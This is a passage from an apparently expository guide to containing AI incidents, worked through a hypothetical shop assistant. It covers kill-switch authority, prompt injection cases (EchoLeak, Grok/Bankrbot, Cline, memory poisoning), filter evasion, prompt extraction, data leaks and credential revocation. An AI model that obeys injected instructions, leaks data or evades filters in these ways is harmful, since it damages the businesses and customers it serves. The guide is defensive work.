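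Many organisations have not settled who that person is. ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in the field. Of these, 32% believed they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, but 56% did not know how long it would take. One in five did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. Norton (2026), in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have*, adds that only 12% said their organisation regularly tests its shutdown or override procedures. Colleagues of some respondents may have known the answers, but whoever notices an incident at 3 a.m. may not know them either.

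One solution is to let whoever runs the system decide. The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, written for state agencies, says that the system's owner should, if possible, stop a system that is causing material harm to citizens. The owner should do this in the first hour, before rating the incident's severity, while the response team has up to four hours to meet. Google has a similar role for generative AI incidents, described in Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*. A single owner leads the response, sets priorities and notifies executives, which is quicker than waiting for their permission.

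Saul would instead base the required level of approval on the effect on the business. This makes sense for the cost of an outage, since a support agent should not have to decide alone whether the shop can lose $40,000 in sales. It works less well for harm to outsiders. An agency that wrongly denies someone benefits may lose no money, so a threshold based on its own losses would never be reached. Virginia's template rates data incidents by the number of people affected, with the highest level starting at 100.

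The two approaches are compatible if the authority to stop the assistant has a time limit. The shop could let the support lead on duty stop it for up to an hour, at a cost of no more than $5,000, and require the head of operations to approve anything longer. If people are in danger, the support lead should be able to keep it stopped whatever the cost.

### What software may stop by itself

Some harm happens too fast to wait for a person to approve the response. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's losses, one of the firm's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the regulator faulted Knight for lacking controls that would halt a system when it behaved abnormally.

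Such controls also act on false alarms. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites research suggesting that fully automatic remediation needs about 99% confidence to avoid disabling critical systems by mistake. The cost model points to a threshold that depends on the action. If an alarm has a probability *q* of being true, acting at once instead of waiting for a person is worthwhile when

$$q\,h\,(1-r) > c$$

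If the harm costs $2,000 an hour, software should disable the shop's refund connector when the alarm is at least 28% likely to be true. It should never stop the whole assistant at that rate of harm, because the stop would cost more than the harm. At $20,000 an hour, a 25% chance that the alarm is true would justify stopping the whole assistant. Requiring a 99% chance makes sense only where an hour of outage costs about as much as an hour of the harm, or where a mistaken stop does lasting damage.

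The cost of a false alarm therefore depends mostly on how the software responds. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) assumed that each false alarm costs $80 to handle. If the shop's software stops the assistant for an hour, the cost is about 60 times as high. An attacker could also trigger an automatic stop by sending text that sets off the alarm.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared automatic and human responses to simulated attacks on a large company's computers. People who reviewed every alert contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate a machine or account immediately, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 a day to 6, but the system contained only 17 attacks. It took 16 actions a day, two of them wrongful. Requiring higher confidence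 reduced the daily number of wrongful actions only slightly, to 1.3 out of 14.

Fewer attacks were contained because the model could also close alerts it judged harmless, and some of those were real attacks. It may be better to let software restrict a system but not dismiss an alarm, so that people still read whatever it does not act on. Canale did not test that combination, but the study concludes that automation suits a narrow set of actions with high confidence and a small blast radius. Two wrongful actions a day, each lasting an hour, would cost the shop $1,000 if they disabled a connector and $10,000 if they stopped the assistant.

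*AIR* (2026) lets agents contain their own incidents by building detection, containment and recovery into the agent's working loop. This could catch ordinary mistakes early, but it does not replace a switch outside the agent. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) grades agents on how quickly they contain a threat and how much unnecessary damage they do. It accepts drastic steps, such as wiping part of a disk to stop a worm, only with evidence that they were necessary and proportionate. The shop could hold its automatic triggers to the same standard by recording what set each one off.

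Using the figures above, the shop might divide authority as follows:

| Action | Cost to the shop | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap one customer's requests | Almost nothing | Software |
| Disable the refund connector | $500 an hour | Software, which alerts the support lead at once |
| Stop the assistant for up to an hour | Up to $5,000 | Support lead on duty |
| Keep the assistant stopped | $5,000 for each further hour | Head of operations |

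The playbook also has to cover the case where nobody can reach the head of operations before the hour ends. If the harm might be permanent, the assistant should stay off. If the shop can fix the harm later, the support lead can restore everything except the suspected part.

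## Containing a prompt injection

If a customer's email has made the assistant issue refunds, disabling the refund connector is a good first action because it stops the refunds even before anyone has found the email. The shop's software is allowed to do this without asking anyone, and keeping the connector disabled costs $500 an hour.

Prompt injection takes two forms. In direct injection, an attacker types hostile instructions into the system, for example by telling a chatbot to forget its rules. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in something the system will read later, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The victim may then be the person using the system at the time. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools to attack AI agents this way.

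### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives the operator's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it.

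Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or scan for hostile text. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but none creates a firm boundary. David C, who thinks there may never be one, compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special privileges on an outsider's behalf. On this view, an injection can do at most what the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) likewise advise operators to assume that the model may follow any hostile instruction that reaches it.

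This is why the controls that responders rely on have to be outside the model.

### Removing the power to act

By default, the team responds to a prompt injection by first removing the system's ability to act or send data out. It then quarantines the hostile content by moving it where no AI system reads. The team can do the first step from a list of connectors prepared in advance. The second requires finding the text, which could take hours in a busy mailbox, and there may be several versions.

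The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises responders who suspect prompt injection to first block the hostile document, web address or email, and to add temporary safeguards such as human approval. It advises disabling tools or making them read-only, and revoking the agent's tokens, only for "agent/tool abuse". The Centre allows an incident to belong to both types, as an email that triggers refunds would. Blocking the content may be enough for a chatbot that has no tools and no private data. If the system can spend money or read other people's files, responders should restrict its tools and revoke its tokens before blocking the content.

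Removing the action also works when nobody is sure that the incident is an injection. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that sent password-reset links to any email address they gave it. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) described this as tricking a chatbot. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed separate code that failed to check whether the address belonged to the account, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026). Under either explanation, disabling the tool was the right step, and Meta could do it without pausing its other AI products. Meta also cancelled the links that the tool had already sent and made affected users reset their passwords. But faster detection would have prevented far more harm than a better choice of containment,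 because the attacks began around 17 April and had affected up to 20,225 accounts by the time Meta discovered them on 31 May.

Teams can easily overlook some of the ways data leaves a system. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email extract confidential data without the user clicking anything. According to OWASP, Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through because its instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient. Copilot could then put confidential data in the address of a web link, which was formatted in a way that got past a second filter. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed it before anyone used it to harm a customer, so EchoLeak shows how filters fail but provides little evidence of how well containment works.

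If the shop's assistant had a similar flaw, turning off refunds and outgoing email would not contain it, because a link in a reply on a staff member's screen could be enough to leak data. The team would also have to block web searches, messages to new recipients, and outside links and images in replies. Similar flaws have appeared since EchoLeak. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) records that Capsule Security found ways to extract company data from Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce through public forms. Both companies issued patches.

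A narrower way to remove the power to act is to limit the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, a rule David C takes from an online discussion. While the shop's assistant reads a customer's email, it could look up only that customer's orders. This would keep much of the service running during an incident, but the shop would have to build it beforehand.

Human approval is another option if an attacker cannot fake it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a weakness that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a user's click before running certain tasks but never checked that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one. The shop's staff should approve refunds by logging in to the refund system itself, where neither the assistant nor the customer's text can trigger an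 approval.

### The Coalition's playbook, branch by branch

The Coalition for Secure AI has published a sample playbook for prompt injection in CACAO, a format for response steps that security software can read and run. The sample's steps contain descriptions but no commands. The first step scans user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known hostile templates. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends. Otherwise, responders work out where the text came from and follow one of three branches, then alert the security team and log the incident.

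| Source of the hostile text | The Coalition's step | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Suspend the session and have a person review its history | The attacker opens another session |
| Retrieved document | Re-score or filter the document | Sessions that have already read it carry on, with working tools |
| Altered configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review | Whoever altered it alters another agent |

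Suspending the session suits a direct attack. It is quick and other customers won't notice it. The shop should also block the sender so the attacker cannot start again under the same name.

Taking the agent offline cuts off all its users, which is reasonable because an altered configuration affects every session. The Coalition's example is a custom version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions that made it keep recommending one brand of shoes. The team should also suspend the account that made the change until they know who was using it.

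The branch for retrieved documents is the weakest. Responders apply stricter checks to the search results, so that suspicious passages rank lower or drop out. The Coalition calls this step "remediation" but calls the steps in the other two branches "containment". "Remediation" is accurate, because re-scoring corrects later searches but doesn't stop anything already under way.

Suppose someone has planted a hostile passage in the shop's returns policy, and 12 open conversations have already retrieved it. Re-scoring the passage doesn't remove it from those conversations, and the model can still issue refunds in each one. The same failure occurred in Zhan and colleagues' smart-home test, where the bad schedule was rejected too late. A lower rank may not even protect new conversations. If the search passes the top five results to the model, a passage that falls from first place to fourth still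 reaches it.

Re-scoring alone is therefore enough only for a system that cannot act and has nothing confidential to reveal, such as an assistant that answers questions from public help pages. For an agent, the team should disable the tools, end the sessions that retrieved the passage, and then remove the passage from the index. The Coalition advises disabling an agent's tools elsewhere in the same framework, and its playbook for poisoned search tags lists removing the suspect item from the index as containment. A responder who had read the whole framework might combine these steps, but software that followed only the injection playbook would leave the tools enabled.

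All three branches also come too late in the playbook. Before containing anything, responders must match the text to a known template and identify its source. If the wording is new, the playbook ends while the refunds continue. If the scan recognises the text, a customer's email to the shop could count as either a user's message or a retrieved document, and the two lead to different actions. The shop can avoid both problems by making the default move as soon as it sees an unexplained refund, before running the scan.

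### What prompt rotation achieves

Prompt rotation helps in two situations. If someone has altered the system prompt, restoring a saved version removes the attacker's instructions from new requests. If someone has got the system to reveal its prompt, replacing the prompt makes what they learned out of date. OWASP warns that attackers sometimes extract a prompt to learn a system's rules, then write an injection to get around them. In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its prompt, which included the chatbot's internal codename, "Sydney".

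Replacing a leaked prompt does not fix the flaw that let it leak, so an attacker can try the same request again. OWASP recommends detecting leaks with canaries, which are strings that appear nowhere else. If the shop puts one in the new prompt, the gateway can block any reply that contains it. A reply that paraphrases the prompt or translates it into French could still get past this check.

Even after the team rotates the prompt, any key in the old one keeps working until someone revokes it. Conversations that were open before the change may also continue with the old prompt, depending on how the application stores it, so the team should end them.

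In the refund case, nobody has exposed or altered the prompt, so rotating it does not address the attack. The new prompt could include a line telling the model never to follow instructions in emails, which may make the attack fail more often. But if the original email stops working, staff may think they have solved the problem when a slightly different email would still succeed.

### What emergency input filters achieve

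An emergency input filter blocks text before it reaches the model. A simple filter matches a sender, a phrase or a web address, while a classifier estimates whether the text is an attempt to instruct an AI. The shop can add a simple filter at the gateway in minutes, and it will stop exact copies of an attack, which helps if an attacker has sent the same email 200 times.

A filter for known phrases is much less useful against an attacker who rewrites the email. David C warns against lists of known bad phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), which tested attacks on customer-service agents using five models, found that splitting a hostile instruction into pieces was the most consistently effective technique. A filter that checks each message separately may pass every piece.

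Even a good filter fails if the attacker can keep trying. If it misses a share *m* of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails gets through is

$$P = 1 - (1-m)^n$$

A filter that catches 95% of hostile emails has a 64% chance of letting at least one through after 20 attempts, and a 92% chance after 50. Real attackers will often do better, because they can learn from their failures and reuse any wording that works. Failed attempts can also alert the shop to an attack. David C advises monitoring for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need to refine an attack before it succeeds.

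Stricter filters also block more emails from genuine customers. Blocking emails that ask for a refund would stop the attack, but also much of the shop's ordinary mail.

Blocking a source can work better than blocking certain words. In May 2026, an attacker sent the chatbot Grok a message in Morse code, which led a second AI agent, Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). A phrase filter would probably have missed the Morse code. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok, which would have blocked the attack however the message was written. The developers lost that rule when they rewrote the software, and they added a stricter one after the theft. The attacker had quickly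 sold the tokens, so the new rule could only prevent future thefts. A team that adds an emergency block should record why it exists, or a later rewrite may remove it.

Text that a filter has blocked can still do harm if another AI system reads it. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Tenet in which a firewall blocked a hostile web request but copied it into a log. An AI agent later read the log, followed the instructions in it and redirected a company's web and email traffic. One coding agent did this in nine of ten attempts. The shop's quarantine therefore has to cover logs and support tickets as well as the mailbox. Staff should also avoid pasting the hostile email into an incident report they plan to summarise with an AI tool.

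### Isolating poisoned memory

Closing a conversation ends an attack only if the attack exists nowhere else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify attacks by where they persist. An ordinary hostile prompt lasts for one session, but a poisoned document stays in the search index and a poisoned memory stays in the memory store. Suppose the email has led the shop's assistant to save a note that a certain customer's refunds need no checks. The assistant can load that note into its next conversation with the customer, even after staff have deleted the email.

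An attacker can plant such a note without access to the memory store. MINJA, a memory injection attack described by the Coalition for Secure AI, used only ordinary, harmless-looking messages to lead an agent to write faulty reasoning and save it. When another user later asked about the same product or patient, the agent retrieved that reasoning and relied on it. The researchers tried this on a medical agent, a shopping adviser and a question-answering agent. As with AgentPoison, ordinary test questions would not reveal the problem. Constantin says researchers published four attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, one of which also used memory.

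In the Coalition's playbook for this attack, responders suspend access to the poisoned part of the memory and isolate the session, then examine the entries and delete or relabel the bad ones. This requires knowing which part is poisoned, and early in an incident the team usually doesn't. The shop can start more broadly:

1. Stop the assistant from saving or loading memories.
2. End open sessions, because they may already have loaded a bad entry.
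3. Keep a copy of the memory store for the investigation.
4. Restore the entries from before the first known hostile email, and check later ones before returning them.

This disrupts the shop only slightly, because the main effect is that customers have to repeat themselves. It would be more disruptive for an agent that needs its memory to finish long tasks. The last step can fail if the attack began earlier than the team believes, so the shop should keep looking for older hostile emails after it restores the memory.

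How the shop stores memories determines how far a bad entry can spread. If the shop keeps each customer's memories separate, the note about refunds can affect only that customer's conversations, but if all customers share one set of memories, it could affect everyone's.

### Cline's containment in February 2026

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, stopped a vulnerable agent within half an hour but still had a security breach eight days later. In December 2025, the company added an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its public code page. The agent could run commands, and Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a hostile report title could take control of it. An attacker could then use files the agent shared with another process to reach the keys Cline used to publish its software. The timeline below combines Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) with Khan's own account,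 *Clinejection* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the weakness privately, and his follow-up messages get no useful answer |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing keys |
| 10 February | Khan forwards an anonymous claim that some of the keys still work |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all of them |
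| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses a working key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, then withdraws the altered one and revokes the key |

Removing the agent prevented new injections through it, but did not disable a key that someone had already copied. Cline had deleted the wrong key on 9 February. Staff then checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the page did not list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether an old key still works instead of relying on the page. It also limits any future agent of this kind to reading, not running commands.

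The damage was small because the program added by the altered version was harmless, though unrequested, and the version was available for only about eight hours, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported. Khan considers the agent the attacker's most obvious route to the key but could not confirm it. Cline had left the first report unanswered for 39 days, so the attacker may have had the key well before containment began.

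Cline's case supports Meghnagi and colleagues' advice to ask what a compromised session could have reached. The shop's assistant holds keys to email, documents and refunds. The team should also replace any of these keys that the hostile email could have made the assistant reveal.

### Refunds triggered by a customer's email

Suppose the shop's support lead notices that the assistant has issued six $200 refunds in the past hour, all for parcels that arrived. Nobody knows why. If the refunds continue at that rate, leaving the assistant alone would cost about $1,200 an hour, while disabling the connector would cost $500 an hour.

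A filter might look cheaper still, because most customers would not notice it. If revoking the refund key stops every refund, a filter alone is the better choice only if it catches more than about 58% of the hostile emails. With ten times as many refunds, it would have to catch about 96%. The shop cannot measure the catch rate in the first hour, and the attacker can lower it by changing the wording. The same email might also contain an instruction to send out customers' addresses, which the calculation leaves out. The support lead should therefore treat the filter as an addition and start with the connector:

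1. Revoke the refund key, and hold the assistant's outgoing messages as drafts, with outside links and images removed.
2. Ask the payment provider to stop any wrongful refund that it has not yet paid.
3. Turn off memory and end the open sessions.
4. Compare the six conversations to find what they have in common, then move the hostile email and every copy of it out of the assistant's reach.
5. Block the sender and close variants of the email.

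The first step takes about 15 minutes, based on the earlier figures, and the assistant may issue one or two more wrongful refunds in that time. The fourth step could take the rest of the morning, but the refunds have stopped by then and the assistant can still draft replies. If the six conversations have nothing in common, the cause may not be an email, but the first step will still have stopped the refunds.

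The shop can let the assistant answer routine questions again once it has cleared the known copies of the email and checked the memory. Refunds should resume later, with a person approving each one. Before making them automatic again, the shop should add a check in the refund system that rejects any refund unless the warehouse has recorded a return or the carrier has reported a loss. The check should also cap each refund at the price of the order. A new hostile email might still cause the model to request a refund for a parcel that arrived safely, but the refund system would reject the request.

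## Containing a data leak

The shop cannot take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it, though it can often recover the money from a wrongful refund. Containing a data leak means stopping further disclosures and, where possible, making the leaked data useless, for example by cancelling a leaked password. The right first action depends on how the data got out, regardless of whether a hostile instruction started the leak.

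| Route | Default move | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A connector returns records the user may not see | Stop the assistant from querying that source | What users have already read, saved or passed on |
| The system shows one user's data to another | Take the affected feature offline for everyone and end open sessions | What the other user saw or saved |
| Staff paste secrets into an outside service | Cancel any pasted key or password | The service's copies of everything else |
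| A model reproduces its training data | Withdraw the version trained on that data, or filter its replies | Earlier disclosures, and copies of the model held elsewhere |

### A connector that returns too much

Suppose the shop also gives its staff an assistant that searches internal documents, and it shows the managers' salaries to a warehouse worker who asks about overtime. A likely cause is that the connector signs in with its own account, which can open every folder. The search then returns whatever that account can read, without checking whether the worker is allowed to see it.

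For this kind of exposure, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises disabling the affected connector or source, such as by no longer indexing or querying it. The team should stop the queries first. Indexing copies document text into the assistant's search index, so if the shop stops only indexing, the assistant can still find the salary file that was copied last month. Correcting the permissions on the original file may not help until the index picks up the change.

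The Centre also suggests restricting the AI feature to a smaller group until the team understands the problem. On its own, this only reduces the number of people who see the wrong documents, unless everyone in the smaller group is allowed to read the whole source. The Centre wants containment to be reversible, which favours switching off queries over deleting the index. Deletion is harder to reverse and destroys evidence of what the assistant could find.

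The salaries may still be in the worker's chat history and the assistant's memory. The team can delete them from both once it has saved a copy for the investigation, but it has to rely on the worker to delete anything copied elsewhere.

### One user's data shown to another: Asana in 2025

A system can store everyone's data correctly and still show it to the wrong person, for example by reusing one person's saved answer for another or by failing to check which company a request comes from. The team often learns of this from a single complaint and cannot tell who else has seen the wrong data. The team should take the feature offline for everyone, because blocking only the customer who complained would not protect anyone else.

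Asana, which makes project management software, did this in June 2025. It had launched a server that let customers search their projects through a chatbot, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software. A bug in the server could show users data from other organisations.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Asana launches the server, apparently with the bug already in it |
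| 4 June | Asana discovers the bug |
| 5 June | Asana's status log lists the server as unavailable |
| 16 June | Asana notifies affected customers directly |
| 17 June | The server returns, and users have to reconnect manually |

The first two dates come from UpGuard, a security company, and the outage dates come from IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which copies the status log. Adversa AI, a security vendor, gives the date of the customer notice but says the shutdown was on 4 June.

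Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The exposed data could include tasks, comments and uploaded files. However, each user's access scope limited what they could see, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data.

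The shutdown affected only customers who had opted in to the server. SANS's *NewsBites* reported that Asana also reset every connection to it, which would have ended any session that began under the faulty version. But the bug had been live for 34 days when Asana found it, so shutting the server down an hour sooner would have made little difference.

Asana was much slower to warn its customers. In its status log, it described the outage as "maintenance" and rated it minor, so a customer who read the log on 5 June had no reason to look for a leak. If Adversa AI's date is right, the direct notice came 12 days after the discovery. Security Boulevard advised customers to review their Asana logs, which is harder if some have expired by then. Customers' chatbots may also have saved text from other organisations, which Asana could not delete.

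### Secrets pasted into an outside service

When an employee pastes company data into a public chatbot, switching off the company's own systems does not contain the leak. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) lists verifying the exposure and preserving evidence before containing the risk. That order is reasonable for a customer list, since the company can do little to make the list useless, but it is too slow for a key. If one of the shop's developers pastes in code containing the refund system's key, the shop should cancel the key immediately and find out later whether anyone saw it. A false alarm would cost the shop $500 for each hour refunds are off.

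If the shop cannot cancel the leaked data, the employee should save a copy of what they pasted, then delete the conversation and any public link to it. The shop should also ask the provider to delete its copies and keep the text out of training. The provider may agree but still hold the text in backups for a while. Often only the employee knows exactly what they pasted, so the team may lose the information it needs most if it threatens to punish them.

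Anything left with the provider is exposed to the provider's own mistakes. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* that a leak at the AI service 302.ai exposed business documents as well as private chats. A company whose staff had used the service could still cancel any keys they had pasted into it, but could not undo the exposure of a contract.

Blocking the chatbot on the company's network stops staff from pasting more data into it from office computers. Those who rely on it may switch to their phones, where the company sees even less, so it helps to offer an approved alternative at the same time.

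### A model that repeats its training data

The Coalition for Secure AI uses the term model inversion for extracting private training data from a model's responses. The shop could have this problem if it had trained vendor A's model further on old support conversations, some of which contained customers' addresses.

Deleting those conversations would not close the leak. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In its simplest form, each step is

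$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k; x_k)$$

where *θ* is the weights, *x* is the text for that step, *L* is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, and *η* sets the size of the step. If an address appears in the text at step 500, that step slightly changes a great many weights to make the address more likely. Step 501 then starts from the changed weights, and so does everything after it. Nobody can simply subtract step 500 later, because all the following steps would have been different without it. Deleting the record changes what the next training run reads but leaves the existing weights as they are.

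Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a record's influence without retraining the whole model, but a response team cannot rely on them in the first hours. If the shop still has a version of the model from before it added the conversations, it should go back to that version. Vendor A's original model would do, although its replies may suit the shop less well.

If there is no clean version, the shop has to limit what gets out:

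- **Filter the replies.** OWASP suggests that when a model's output matches the pattern of a secret, software should block the response and replace the credential. The shop could do the same for known addresses, as long as the gateway checks each reply before the customer sees any of it. A translated or misspelled address may still get through.
- **Limit the queries.** OWASP also recommends throttling or disabling accounts that send unusually many. If a certain prompt draws out an address once in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends 10,000 a day will see it about ten times. With a cap of 100 a day, they have a 10% chance on the first day but a 63% chance within ten days. A cap therefore buys time for a better fix.
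- **Restrict the users.** The shop can limit the model to staff who may already see the data, which removes most of the harm but also most of the service.

Lowering the temperature may make this leak worse, because the tokens of a memorised address may well be the top-scoring ones.

All of these measures depend on the shop controlling access to the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can query their own copy without any filter or cap. OWASP's longer-term remedies include retraining, possibly with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the weights.

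### Revoking credentials

For the other three routes, the team often has to cancel the credentials that give the assistant access to the data. Changing a password may not be enough. When someone connects the assistant to the support mailbox, the sign-in service checks their password once and then issues tokens, strings of characters that prove the connector has permission. The connector then uses a token instead of the password, and the mailbox may accept it even after the password has changed.

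The team can work through the credentials in five steps:

1. Find every key, token and delegated permission that the system holds. A delegated permission lets an application act on behalf of a person. Besides the shop's own records, staff should check each connected system's list of authorised applications, which may show credentials that nobody wrote down.
2. Revoke those that can still reach the leaking data. In routine maintenance, staff usually issue the new key before cancelling the old one so that nothing stops working. During a leak they should cancel the old one first and accept the interruption.
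3. End active sessions, including those in applications that keep their own sign-in records.
4. Issue replacements with narrower rights. The old key might have been able to export every order, while the new one can look up one order at a time.
5. Confirm that the old credentials fail by trying each one with a harmless request, as Cline now does.

Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, shows why the second and third steps are separate. An access token opens an application and lasts for one hour by default, and a refresh token is used to get the next access token. Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user's account, revoke the refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. In the online admin centre, Microsoft (2026) tells them to clear the "Account enabled" setting and then select "Revoke sessions". If the company also runs its own user directory, Microsoft tells them to reset the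 password as well, twice if an intruder may have taken over the account.

Even after all this, an access token may keep working until it expires. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that Microsoft 365 access tokens can't be revoked. If the shop's connector read 40 customer records a minute, a token with half an hour left could expose another 1,200, so the team should also block the connector at the system that holds the records. Some Microsoft applications support continuous access evaluation, which can cut off a token almost immediately, but the shop would need to check beforehand whether each application supports it.

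Entra ID also cannot directly cancel session tokens that applications issue themselves. It can notify connected applications that an account is no longer active, but these updates typically run only every 20 to 40 minutes.

IBM recommends writing a rule in advance that blocks all access, leaving it unassigned, and applying it to the affected users when an incident begins. This saves time because staff do not have to write and check the rule under pressure. IBM says the rule also neutralises existing access tokens, but the shop should test this on its own connectors before relying on it.

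### Inventories of machine identities

Much of this work is difficult because the credentials belong to software. Saul calls these credentials non-human identities and says that the ones AI systems create never appear in the inventories responders use. He lists six types. The examples below show what each might be in the shop and what revoking it could break.

| Type | Example in the shop | What revoking it could break |
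|---|---|---|
| Service account | The account that searches internal documents | Staff searches of the returns policy |
| API key | The key to vendor A's model | Any other application that shares the key |
| OAuth token (a delegated permission) | The token that opens the support mailbox | Delivery notices that the warehouse takes from the same mailbox |
| Trust between agents | The refund agent's right to take cases from the delivery agent | Refunds for lost parcels |
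| Pipeline credential | The key that copies new documents into the search index | Updates to prices and policies |
| Orchestration secret | The key for the software that starts and schedules the agents | Every agent at once |

An unlisted credential that the team misses keeps working, and the leak may continue. Revoking one without knowing what else uses it may stop other operations, such as shipping parcels from the warehouse. Saul says that teams without an inventory cannot tell which business function has just lost the access it depends on.

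Saul wants the inventory to record each identity's permissions, normal behaviour and business function. Each identity should also have a human owner who understands both the technical and the business side. There should be a tested procedure for revoking each identity, stating who does it, how, and how they check the result. Saul says the teams that respond fastest have prepared this way, though he bases this on his team's experience with AWS customers, not a measured comparison. He advises starting with one system, which is sensible because the shop could list the assistant's credentials in an afternoon.

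During a leak, the team may find a key that nobody recognises. If the key gives access to the leaking data, the team should revoke it, tell the other departments immediately, and have someone ready to issue a replacement with narrower access for whatever breaks. If the key doesn't give access to that data, revoking it can wait until someone has traced what uses it.

### How the legal deadline affects the first hours

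Under the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, an organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The deadline still applies after the leak is contained. The team should therefore record when it became reasonably certain that personal data had leaked, and have someone start counting the people affected while others work on containment.

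The team can send the notice before it has the full story. The law firm White & Case (2026) says that first reports are necessarily very general and that companies send the details later. Someone should bring in the company's lawyers during the first hours, because other deadlines may apply. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach laws.

A supplier that handles personal data for other companies must tell them about a leak without undue delay, since they may have to notify regulators themselves. A delay, such as the 12 days Adversa AI reports for Asana, also leaves those companies less time to limit the damage on their side.

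The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and focusing the duty on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Playbooks should use the 72-hour deadline for now.

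### One customer sees another's orders

A customer tells a shop that its assistant sent her a list of three parcels she never ordered, with a stranger's name and address. The support lead looks up one of the order numbers and finds it is real, so the model did not invent the list. Nobody knows how the stranger's details got into the reply or how many other customers have received something similar.

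The wrongful refunds all went through one connector, but the leaked details could have come from the order lookup, the assistant's memory, a store of saved replies or a model trained on old conversations. If one reply in 200 contains someone else's details and the assistant sends 40 replies a minute, there will be 12 disclosures an hour. A 45-minute discussion of the cause would allow nine more.

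The support lead should therefore stop the whole assistant and put up the contact form. The shop's rules let the lead do this for an hour, at a cost of $5,000, without anyone else's approval. Holding the replies as drafts would not work well, because staff would have to read 2,400 of them every hour, and another customer's order list looks normal unless the reader checks whose it is.

The team can use that hour to examine the record of the bad reply, which should show what the assistant looked up and what text it received:

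- If the order lookup returned the stranger's parcels, the team revokes that connector's key and lets the assistant answer general questions. Lookups should return only when the order system itself checks who the customer is and refuses to release anyone else's records.
- If the details came from memory or a saved reply, the team keeps both switched off, ends the open sessions and restores the order lookup.
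- If the details appear nowhere in the text the model received, they probably came from its training, and the shop should go back to vendor A's original model.

If nobody kept a record, the team cannot tell these causes apart, so it should disable all four possible sources and let the assistant answer only from public documents.

Meanwhile, another staff member searches the replies already sent for order numbers that do not belong to the recipient. This shows how many people the leak affected and whom the shop has to contact. If the GDPR applies and the support lead confirmed the order at 9:45, the shop has until 9:45 on Friday to notify the regulator. The shop can ask the recipients to delete the replies but cannot check whether they have. Before writing to everyone, staff should phone any customer the disclosure might endanger, such as someone who has asked the shop to keep their address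 private.

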